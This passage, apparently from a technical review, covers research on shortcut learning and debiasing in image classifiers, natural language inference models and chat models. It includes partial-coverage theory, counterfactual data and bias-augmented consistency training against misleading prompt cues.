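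Alavi found that randomising any one of eight shortcuts in an image classifier rarely changed an answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in log-odds found all eight in every run.

A shortcut's weight can actually grow if the shortcuts are not independent. Suppose two shortcuts always agree in training and together provide 1.5 units of evidence. A model may give each a weight of 0.75. If developers then randomise one, the other becomes the only source of that evidence and its weight rises to 1.5. This cannot explain the results on UrbanCars, where the shortcuts were independent given the label, but biases in natural text often occur together.

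### Tests in simulations and image classifiers

When Alavi fitted logistic regression to simulated data, the rule gave the wrong outcome for only 0.39% of 7,680 groups, and those groups were all near ties. Of the groups that the theory predicted would get worse, 98.4% did. These results depend on editing every training example. When Alavi edited only half of them, the covered shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

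Deep networks don't have to follow a linear rule, so Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. After ordinary training, the network scored 99.2% on similar images and 0% on images where all four shortcuts mismatched the label. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the 73% or so that the network could reach using the animal alone.

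Alavi trained networks with every combination of covered shortcuts, which gave 512 measurements of how covering one more shortcut affected one group's accuracy. The change was statistically significant in 72.5% of cases, and 97.6% of the significant changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut was aligned and an uncovered one was still misaligned. The theory predicted no change for groups with no misaligned uncovered shortcuts, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Its rule assumes that the core feature, here the animal, indicates the correct class, but the animal was sometimes hard to recognise in these photographs, and aligned shortcuts had been helping the network classify them correctly.

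The effect is smaller when the core feature is strong. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, added a watermark as a second shortcut, and fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misaligned, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on images where both were misaligned. The two groups ended up with almost equal accuracy, as the rule predicts. Covering the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with misaligned backgrounds. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

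The most direct test of transfer used the eight-shortcut classifier. Alavi covered four of the shortcuts, training with both edited images and a consistency penalty, and tested the network on the 15 groups where those four were aligned and at least one of the other four was misaligned. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven groups got significantly worse and none improved. Alavi concludes that this rules out transfer to uncovered shortcuts. The fall in accuracy cannot establish that on its own, because the network had lost the support of the covered shortcuts, which would lower accuracy even if its weights on the uncovered ones had shrunk a little. The measured saliences are better evidence. They were about 15 to 17 for the uncovered shortcuts and near 0 for the covered ones, so any transfer was far from complete.

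Alavi also saw a possible case of the effect in text. Alavi trained BERT for natural language inference on sentence pairs that another model had rewritten, then tested it on pairs whose shared words are misleading. Training on the first type of rewrite, which made the second sentence wordier, lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%. Adding up to five more types raised it to 62.3%. But the first type was also the most likely to change the correct label, so the initial drop may have come from bad edits instead of lost support.

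### Edits that damage the core feature

Developers increasingly use generative models to edit training data and a second model, the validator, to reject edits that change the right answer. The validator misses some of these edits. For example, an edit meant to replace the forest behind a land bird might redraw the bird as a waterbird and keep the label "land bird". A model trained on this example learns that the bird's appearance is unreliable.

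In the logistic model, these false accepts lower the core feature's salience. Let p be the probability that the core feature is right. Let q be the reliability of a single feature whose salience equals that of all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Alavi proves that every group stays correct only if the share of false accepts is below

tolerance = (p − q) ÷ (2p − 1)

With a core salience of 2.0, p is 0.88. If the edits cover every shortcut except the one with salience 1.2, q is 0.77 and the tolerance is about 15%. If they cover every shortcut, q is 0.5 and the tolerance is 50%. Partial coverage therefore leaves less room for editing mistakes.

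A model trained to fit noiseless data perfectly can be much more fragile. If the uncovered shortcuts predict the label correctly on every training example, the core feature and the label disagree only on false accepts. A model can fit a false accept by dropping the core feature and relying on the shortcuts. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights prevented this.

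The bird photographs showed a similar but less extreme pattern. With only the background covered, a 5% rate of false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The tolerances Alavi calculated in advance, 10% for this case and 50% for full coverage, were too high. Alavi then adjusted them for the smaller number of waterbirds and got 3% and 21%, which match the results, but made this adjustment after seeing the failure. In the cat and dog network, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear threshold.

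Consistency training made the damage worse. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, adding the consistency penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 96.9% to 85.9%. When an edit has changed the bird, penalizing the network for changing its prediction trains it to ignore birds. A similar problem could arise in language models if developers generate cues automatically and some cues contain real evidence, such as a valid reason for the answer a user suggests.

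Many of the edits that a validator accepts can be bad. Alavi applied one popular image editor to three datasets and used a vision-language model to check the results. Between 39% and 81% of the accepted edits had altered the main object. Pasting the original object back after each edit reduced that share to almost zero, but many of the accepted edits then failed to change the shortcut.

### Which shortcuts a network learns first

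Alavi's theorems describe the end of training, when each feature has its final weight. Before then, features can compete, and removing one may change how much the network learns about another.

When Li and colleagues tested EIIL on UrbanCars, training its first model for one more pass through the data reversed which shortcut the method removed and which it exposed. EIIL starts from the errors of that first model, here an ordinary classifier. After one pass, the classifier's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were close to 71%. When EIIL used the model from the first pass, the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds shrank to 4.2 points and the loss on unusual objects grew to 24.7. When it used the model from the second pass, the losses were 21.5 points on unusual backgrounds and 6.8 on unusual objects.

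Two theoretical papers from 2026 help explain why networks learn some features before others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small neural network with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither predicts it alone. A third input is a shortcut that usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the shortcut is reliable enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where it matches the label and 0% on the rest, even after as much training as the network would need to learn the two-input rule without the shortcut.

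This happens because training responds mainly to examples the model has not yet fitted. An example's influence is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the model's log-odds for the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the model favors neither label and 0.018 when γ is 4. Once the shortcut makes the network confident on most examples, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the core rule. The theorem covers only shortcuts whose failures become very rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a less reliable shortcut, the network eventually learned the core rule, mostly in separate neurons, but kept the shortcut.

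In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reach a related result using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes a network's output on others. The kernel splits what a network can learn into components, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. The error left in a component after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. If a shortcut's eigenvalue is four times that of the core feature, 32% of the core feature's error remains when the shortcut's error has fallen to 1%. For linear networks and data that form clusters, Lim and colleagues prove that features shared by larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues. Shortcuts are often such features, because most training examples contain them.

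These features also keep more influence after training if examples vary within each cluster. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

weight = share of the data ÷ (average variance + share of the data)

With an average variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so cluster size matters much less. Lim and colleagues also show that penalising large outputs, a common general-purpose debiasing method, does not remove this preference for large clusters.

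For transfer, these results suggest that a dominant shortcut may limit how much a network learns other features. Removing it from the training data could then lead the network to learn either the core feature or the next easiest shortcut. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report evidence of this kind of competition in *MiMu*. An image classifier trained with both background and watermark shortcuts did better on altered images than one trained with the background shortcut alone, which suggests that reliance on the watermark had replaced some of the reliance on the background. They infer that eliminating a weak shortcut could increase reliance on a strong one, but this experiment added a shortcut and did not remove one.

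It is unclear how far this applies to language models fine-tuned after extensive pretraining, because they may already represent the core feature. In Alavi's cat and dog network, which had no earlier training, retraining only the final layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. In the bird network, which was first trained on ImageNet, the figures were 95.7% and 98.2%. The bird network already represented the bird well and only had to learn to use that representation, whereas the cat and dog network had barely learned to represent the animal.

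### What positive transfer would require

In Alavi's edited data, an uncovered shortcut still predicts the label, so training keeps rewarding the model for using it. Fine-tuning a language model against user suggestions differs because the training prompts contain no mislabelled examples, so training does not directly reward or penalise the model's response to them. If the two cues act through separate weights, the model's response to mislabelled examples stays the same.

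The outcome would be different if the shortcuts shared a representation. Suppose a suggestion that the answer is B raises the log-odds of B by 1.2, entirely through an internal signal meaning "the prompt points to B". A mislabelled example pointing to B also raises them by 1.2, with 0.8 coming through the same signal and 0.4 through another route. Training that removes the model's response to the signal eliminates the effect of suggestions and reduces that of mislabelled examples to 0.4. The theorem does not cover this case because it gives each shortcut its own weight. If the training data did include mislabelled examples, and they usually pointed to the right answer, keeping the shared signal would help the model fit the data, so the correction would be weaker for both cues.

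A model's answers can also improve while its response to the held-out cue stays the same. If the core salience is 1.0 and the cue pushes toward the wrong answer with a salience of 1.2, the model favors the wrong answer by 0.2. If fine-tuning raises the core salience to 1.5, the model favors the right answer by 0.3, and a test that counts correct answers would show positive transfer. This may partly explain why further training without any cues reduced the bias of GPT-3.5. Researchers could distinguish this effect from a shared representation by measuring how far the cue moves the log-odds before and after training. That movement would shrink if training removed a shared signal, but would stay the same if training only strengthened the core feature.

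## Transfer between dataset shortcuts in text classifiers

If the partial-coverage theorem holds for language, debiasing a text classifier against one shortcut should leave the others in place, and may expose them. Most tests of this use natural language inference. Those from before 2025 are dated because they used BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which are much smaller than today's chat models, fine-tuned on a single dataset.

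### The shortcuts in natural language inference

A model for this task reads a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In the main datasets, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels, and their habits left patterns in the wording. Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are linked to entailment, and negation words such as "not" and "never" often appear with contradiction.

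These patterns predict many of the labels. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on only the hypothesis. It labelled 60.4% of examples correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier given only the lengths of the two sentences reached 41.3%.

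Researchers measure reliance on word overlap with HANS, a test set in which the two sentences in each pair share most of their words but only half the pairs are entailments. They measure reliance on the hypothesis alone by collecting examples in which patterns in the hypothesis suggest the wrong label.

### Training on what a weak model gets wrong

The standard correction for a known shortcut, used in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), begins with a bias model that can see only the shortcut, such as the share of words in common. Developers freeze this model and use it to steer the training of the main one. If b is the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label, two common versions are

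reweighting: the example counts with weight 1 − b

product of experts: combined probability of each label ∝ main model's probability × bias model's probability

Suppose the hypothesis repeats every word of the premise, and the bias model gives 90% to entailment and 5% to each other label. Under reweighting, the example has weight 0.1 if the label is entailment and 0.95 if it is contradiction. In a product of experts, training improves the two models' combined prediction. If the label is entailment, that prediction is already correct with 90% confidence when the main model gives every label equal probability, so the example changes the main model little. If the label is contradiction, the main model must favour contradiction over entailment by more than 18 to 1 for the combined prediction to favour contradiction. After training, developers use only the main model. A third method, confidence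 regularisation, trains the main model to copy an ordinary model's predictions, but with less confidence on examples the bias model gets right.

### Debiasing against one shortcut and testing another

Liu and colleagues used the first two methods to debias BERT against each of three shortcuts, then tested each debiased model on the other two. The table shows accuracy with reweighting on test sets designed so that each shortcut fails.

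| Debiased against | Word overlap test | Hypothesis-only test | Sentence length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 73.9% | 82.2% |
| Word overlap | 69.2% | 70.6% | 82.3% |
| Hypothesis alone | 65.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Sentence length | 56.9% | 75.2% | 82.6% |

Each correction improved the score on the test for the shortcut it targeted. Scores on held-out shortcuts rose in three of six cases and fell in the other three, and the largest change was a loss of 6.9 points on word overlap after debiasing against length. With a product of experts, none of the six improved. The small differences mean little, because HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) found a standard deviation of about 6 points for ordinary BERT on the non-entailed half of HANS. But the two largest losses, on word overlap after debiasing against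 length and on hypothesis-only patterns after debiasing against word overlap, appeared with both methods.

Real datasets contain unlisted shortcuts, so a lower score could have several causes. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six datasets with one core feature and two shortcuts, all independent of each other. In one dataset, the model had to recognise synonyms and antonyms. The known shortcut was a particular word that went with each label, and the hidden shortcut was that the two sentences opened with the same phrase only in entailments. The researchers debiased BERT against the known shortcut and measured how often its answers agreed with each shortcut. Agreement of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence.

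Reweighting on this dataset cut agreement with the known shortcut from 0.90 to 0.49 but raised agreement with the hidden one from 0.75 to nearly 1. Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut stayed at about 67%. Reweighting and the product of experts increased agreement with the hidden shortcut on all six datasets, and confidence regularisation did so on three. A check with a larger model, DeBERTa, led to the same conclusion.

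This is good evidence that coverage matters, but it does not show that the model learned to weight the hidden shortcut more heavily. The rise could be exposure, as in Alavi's model, where removing the known shortcut leaves the hidden one to determine more answers with its weight unchanged. Ravichander and colleagues measured answers, not log-odds, so their results cannot distinguish exposure from growth in that weight.

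Correcting for every shortcut was not always enough either. When Ravichander and colleagues included only the known shortcut in the data and removed its influence, accuracy on a task that required common sense to resolve a pronoun went from 50.3% to at most 52.8%, close to guessing. The linear theory assumes that the model can use the core feature once the shortcuts are gone, but BERT could not do so here.

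### Biases that nobody has named

Building a bias model requires knowing the shortcut. Two methods from 2020 avoid this requirement by assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so that a sufficiently limited model will learn mostly shortcuts.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, assume that a model learns shortcuts early. They first created an artificial shortcut by adding a number to 30% of the training examples, which usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the number was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. The theories of shortcut competition predict this order of learning. For real data, they trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 examples and used it as the bias model for the other 390,000 or so. Sanh and colleagues instead assume that a weak model learns shortcuts.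 Their bias model was trained on all the data but had 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model.

Both bias models learned known shortcuts without anyone specifying them. Sanh and colleagues examined the 1,000 training examples on which the weak model was most confidently wrong. In 43% of them, the model had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43%, entailment for a pair with high word overlap.

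Utama and colleagues found that reweighting with the unnamed bias model raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% reached with a bias model designed for word overlap. They also tested models trained with confidence regularisation on four other inference datasets. The word-overlap model helped on two and hurt on two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. The unnamed bias model helped on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

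The bias model had learned word overlap, although the developers had not named it, so training acted on that shortcut directly. The HANS gain is therefore not transfer from one shortcut to another. The method extends coverage to whatever shortcuts the bias model learns, but it misses those that models learn late or that only a large model can detect. Song and colleagues review several studies in which larger language models were more prone than smaller ones to shortcuts in their prompts, which is a reason to doubt that weak models will find every shortcut.

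Sanh and colleagues' product of experts did not correct the word-overlap and negation shortcuts equally well, although the shortcuts' shared learning speed helped to find both. It raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4% but lowered it on the entailed half from 98.1% to 81.1%, so part of the gain came from predicting entailment less often. On examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy went from 77.0% to 76.5%, although the weak model had clearly learned the negation shortcut.

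The assumption can also fail when a limited model learns part of the core relation, which the method then discounts. Utama and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they trained BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning. A product of experts raised the score on questions with nearly the same words but different meanings from 17.6 to 69.4, but cut the score on ordinary duplicates from 87.9 to 77.4. They reduced such losses by gradually restoring the weight of the discounted examples, but restoring it fully brought the shortcut back.

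### Covering several biases at once

If coverage is the problem, correcting several shortcuts together could help, but the result depends heavily on how the corrections are combined. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights from their three bias models, accuracy on HANS was 54.6%, below the 63.8% from ordinary training. Multiplication may discard too much data, since an example that each bias model solves with 60% confidence gets a weight of 0.4³, or 0.064. Combining the predictions of three separately debiased models gave 72.5%, though ensembles often beat single models even without debiasing.

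Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) tried a gentler way of combining biases in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. The task was to find the answer to a question within a passage. One bias model was given only the question word, such as "when", another only the passage, and a third only the sentence most similar to the question. The fourth was a very simple network. In a dataset of questions typed into Google, 65% of the training examples could be solved by at least one bias model, and 23% by all four. Wu and colleagues applied the smallest of the four biases' discounts to each example, so an example kept its full weight unless every bias model could solve it.

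They then compared this with correcting only the strongest bias, similarity between the question and a sentence:

| Training | Same dataset | Average of six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 34.0% |
| Debiased against one bias | 58.3% | 34.3% |
| Debiased against four biases | 65.0% | 36.4% |

The result agrees with the coverage prediction, but two other factors may have contributed to it. Correcting four biases this way discounts far fewer examples than correcting one. The method also trains on another model's predictions instead of the bare labels, which can help by itself. A second version of the method can be trained without those predictions, and the debiased model then did worse on the new datasets than a model trained in the ordinary way.

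### Edits that reverse the label

All of these methods weaken shortcuts, while a different approach strengthens the core feature by asking people to flip a text's correct label with as few changes as possible. For example, they might change "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and Hovy, 2020) used a linear model to explain why training on both versions can reduce reliance on irrelevant words. Everything the editor leaves alone appears equally often with both labels, so it stops predicting the label. In principle this removes every shortcut at once, including those nobody knows about.

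Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, pointed out that counterfactual augmentation also removes every core feature that the editors leave unchanged. In the example, the number of children matters too, but a linear model trained on that pair would give "two" no weight and so would miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating".

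Their linear model shows when this does more harm than good. The core features and the shortcuts have equal total strength, measured by the squared size of their average values, and all the noise has variance 1. Let a be the share of the core features' strength that belongs to the edited ones. The error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of the best model that uses only core features, on data where the shortcuts carry no information. Working through the equations gives

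error with no edited data = 1/6

error with edited data = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the edits cover a quarter of the core strength, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without edits. If they cover all of it, the error is zero. Joshi and He put the break-even share at about 0.77, but these equations give 0.5. With either figure, edits that cover only a small part of the core strength lead to a larger error than no edits.

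*When Removing One Bias from a Neural Model Removes Others* tests the prediction by sorting human edits into types and fine-tuning RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, and the comparison model was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy on each type of edit.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
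|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word swaps helped with word swaps and hurt on the five other types. Training on insertions helped with deletions and hurt on the other four types. Phrase swaps, the broadest category, transferred best. A second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gave more positive transfer. Training on word swaps improved accuracy there on all five types tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Only 683 of that dataset's 9,427 training examples contained edits, so the unedited core features still matched the label in most of the data, which may explain the difference.

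When Joshi and He held the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. This is the clearest support in this literature for the prediction that variety matters more than quantity. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, likewise found that a diverse set of edits reduced unintended bias in classifiers for sexism and hate speech. Adding more edits of the same few kinds soon stopped helping, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results on Joshi and He's different inference dataset. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found no advantage for edited data.

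Human edits can even strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is often the easiest way to turn a sentence into a contradiction, so the edited data linked negation to contradiction more strongly than the original data. On examples where a negation word did not signal contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data.

*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) similarly found that adding counterexamples to a shortcut improved performance on examples like them but did not make models rely more on strong features in general. With fewer than 100,000 counterexamples, the models still failed on examples that contained only the strong feature.

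### Automatic discovery and distillation

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tries to cover more shortcuts by listing them automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false. A statistical test selects the patterns that predict a label. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some texts while preserving the correct answer, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

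The method found ten patterns in the main inference dataset, including versions of word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold but affected neither model, which contradicts the linear theory's assumption that a shortcut's strength in the data determines how much a given model uses it.

Debiasing BERT against the patterns it used raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while RoBERTa improved less, from 74.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy on SNLI, another inference dataset, barely changed for either model. The correction again helped with the shortcuts it covered, but it cannot cover shortcuts of topic or style that no simple program can detect. The best method depended on the task. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups worked best for BERT on toxic comments, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%,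 but it did not improve accuracy on inference.

Developers often compress a trained model by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the outputs of the original, called the teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested whether debiasing survives distillation, using eight debiasing methods on text and images. Students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on data designed to defeat shortcuts. Most of that loss probably comes from the students' smaller size, because models of the same size debiased directly, without a teacher, differed from the students by only 0.7 points on average on the difficult data.

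Distillation also changed robustness to some biases more than others, even when overall robustness stayed about the same. Larger students sometimes became more prone to one bias and more resistant to another. A transfer result measured on a teacher may therefore not hold for the compressed model that people use.

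## Transfer between misleading prompt cues

In experiments on chat models, fine-tuning a model against one misleading prompt cue often changes its response to others, by an amount that depends on the cue, the model and the training method. If each cue acted through separate weights, training against one should leave the model's response to the others unchanged.

### How BCT works

Developers first ask the model a question without any cue and save its full response, including any reasoning. They then add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, and fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the cued prompt. With π₀ for the original model and π for the model in training,

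y = a response sampled from π₀( · | prompt without the cue)

loss = −log π( y | prompt with the cue )

Suppose the model's original reasoning leads to C and the added text suggests B. Training makes that saved reasoning more likely, whether or not C is correct. Because the suggested option is random, it is sometimes correct, so training does not teach the model that suggestions are always wrong.

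Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would keep following instructions. The control used the same mixture and amount of text, but its prompts contained no suggestions. Training questions came from three datasets of science and reasoning problems. Most test questions came from four other datasets, covering logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They averaged the results over eight fine-tuning runs.

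The researchers tested eight held-out biases. The first three are mislabelled examples, black squares and the order of the answers. In the fourth, the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" In the fifth, the researchers insert a wrong answer as if the model had already given it, then ask for an explanation. The sixth adds an argument for a wrong option, and the seventh adds an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, such as its first letter. In the eighth, the model sees solved examples in which every good bet happened to win, then judges whether another bet was worth taking.

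### Results for the eight held-out biases

The last column of the table compares BCT with the control. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the BRR is how often the model changes its answer.

| Bias | BRR before training | BRR ratio, control | BRR ratio, BCT | Reduction beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (trained) | 23% | 0.72 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Mislabelled example | 36% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 63% |
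| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 0.78 | 0.34 | 56% |
| Black squares | 52% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 38% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 0.87 | 0.42 | 52% |
| Outcomes of bets | 34% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 25% |
| Planted earlier answer | 33% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 1.08 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Answer order | 51% | 0.94 | 0.95 | none |
| Held-out average | 43% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 28% |

On average, BCT removed 37% of the held-out bias (leaving a ratio of 0.63) and the control removed 12% (leaving 0.88). Since 0.63 ÷ 0.88 is about 0.72, debiasing reduced the bias by about 28% beyond what further training achieved alone. BCT did better than the control on every held-out bias except answer order. The average of 0.63 is the mean BRR after training divided by the mean BRR before, so it gives the strongest biases the most weight. The simple mean of the eight ratios is 0.60.

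Black squares and irrelevant facts have almost the same BCT ratio, but the control, further training alone, removed a third of the squares' influence and only an eighth of the facts' influence. Training against suggestions therefore accounts for more of the improvement on facts than on squares.

BCT also reduced biased answers that were backed by coherent reasoning. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to questions on academic subjects and looked for coherent reasoning that supported the wrong answer a cue had suggested. They found it in 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of those after BCT.

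The BCT ratios for held-out biases range from 0.29 to 0.95, and the researchers saw no obvious pattern in them. They suggested reasons for the two weakest results only after seeing them. The theories of transfer offer other explanations, but nobody had used those to predict the ratios either.

### Similarity between cues

Outside researchers cannot see GPT-3.5's activations, so they can use the table to test only a cruder version of the overlap prediction, which assumes that cues that look alike have similar directions. The results contradict this version. Chua and colleagues considered planted answers and mislabelled examples the closest to a user's suggestion, because all three state that a particular option is correct. Mislabelled examples had the strongest transfer, but planted answers had some of the weakest. Irrelevant facts and black squares fell in between, although neither expresses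 an opinion about the answer.

The size of the reductions is more informative. If we treat the 63% reduction for mislabelled examples as a squared cosine, the direction for that cue has a cosine of about 0.8 with the direction for the suggestion. The same calculation for arguments gives about 0.4. The comparison is loose, because the theory concerns squared prediction errors and the BRR is a difference between two rates. But both cosines are far larger than we would expect between random directions in a large model, so if the linear account applies to GPT-3.5 at all, the model must represent these cues in related ways.

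If some pairs of cues were more alike than others for any language model, different models should rank the held-out cues similarly. Gupta and colleagues tested five of the same held-out cues on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For these two models, each ratio in the table is the share of correct answers that a wrong cue overturned after BCT, divided by the share it overturned before BCT.

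| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (trained) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Planted earlier answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Black squares | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| Mislabelled examples | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.46 |

Ranked by transfer, the held-out cues fall in almost the same order in Gemma and Llama. The order in GPT-3.5 is mostly different, though arguments also come last there. Bias from mislabelled examples, the cue with the best transfer in GPT-3.5, did not clearly change in either of the smaller models, and neither did bias from black squares in Llama. The increases in bias from arguments are larger than chance would explain.

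The smaller models answered with only a letter, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning first. Transfer can still occur after training on bare answers. When Chua and colleagues removed the reasoning from the cued training examples, the average ratio on held-out biases was 0.70, well below the control's 0.88. But they tested that model on prompts that asked for reasoning, so the difference in test format could still explain part of the disagreement.

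### Variety in the training cues

Invariance learning and the consistency bounds both suggest that varying the training cues should help more than adding questions with the same cue. The GPT-3.5 results are consistent with this. Training with a single phrasing gave an average ratio of 0.80, which is 0.08 below the control, while training with many paraphrases gave 0.63, which is 0.25 below. About two thirds of the benefit beyond the control therefore depended on the variety. The full training set also included negated suggestions and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt, so wording may not have been the only difference.

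The number of training examples with cues mattered much less. Chua and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 100,000 examples, 2,000 of which contained cues, a fifth of the usual number. The average ratio was 0.66, almost as good as in the main experiment.

Variety explains why the average improved but not why some biases improved more than others. Training also did not make the model more consistent in general. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each question and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. A model that gives the same answer ten times scores 0 bits, and one that answers A seven times, B twice and C once scores 1.16. The original model scored 1.01 and both trained models scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower score was possible.

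This fits the linear theory's prediction that training does not make answers agree across changes that were absent from training. However, the held-out cues were also absent from training, and most of them lost influence. BCT may have taught GPT-3.5 only to discount text that points to an option, but this is also a guess made after the results were known. It is incomplete as well, because the model became less responsive to some instructions that do not point to an option. On tasks where the correct response conflicts with habit, such as copying a sentence with its mistakes intact, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control.

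The position of a cue can matter more than its wording. Gupta and colleagues always put the training cue before the question, then tested cues at four places in the prompt. When the cue came before the answer options, BCT reduced the influence of new wordings about as much as that of familiar ones. When it came after the options, the benefit mostly disappeared, and at the end of the prompt BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions slightly more than before. This looks like the switching predictor from invariance learning, which ignores a shortcut on inputs near the training data and uses it elsewhere.

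Placing the training cues at all four positions fixed the failure at the end of the prompt in both models. In Llama, however, it halved the benefit for cues at the start. The researchers spread the same number of questions over four positions, so each position had only about a quarter of the examples. That may explain the smaller benefit, although the linear theory, which assumes unlimited data, does not predict it. Varied positions may also be one reason BCT transferred better in GPT-3.5 than in Llama.

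### Answer order

Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT did not help with answer order because the prompt contains no cue text that the model could learn to ignore. If so, training against one textual cue should transfer to others but not to answer order.

An experiment in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions that included a claim that most people choose a particular option. The claim was right half the time. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following the claim to a wrong one. They then tested the model on appeals to authority, distracting information and answer order.

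In the main test, on subjects that did not appear in training, the results match the explanation. When an authority supported a wrong answer, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 68.5% to 72.9% after training. Training did not reduce the effect of answer order. The untrained model was right on 93.2% of questions when the correct option came first and 47.7% when it came second. The trained model was right on 90.4% and 40.9%, so the gap grew from 45.5 to 49.5 percentage points.

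On new questions from the subjects used in training, the gap instead shrank from 51.3 points to 24.8. In a smaller Qwen model, the gap also grew on new subjects and shrank on familiar ones. An improvement is therefore possible even without cue text. The model might have depended less on order because it knew the familiar subjects better, but the experiment did not test this.

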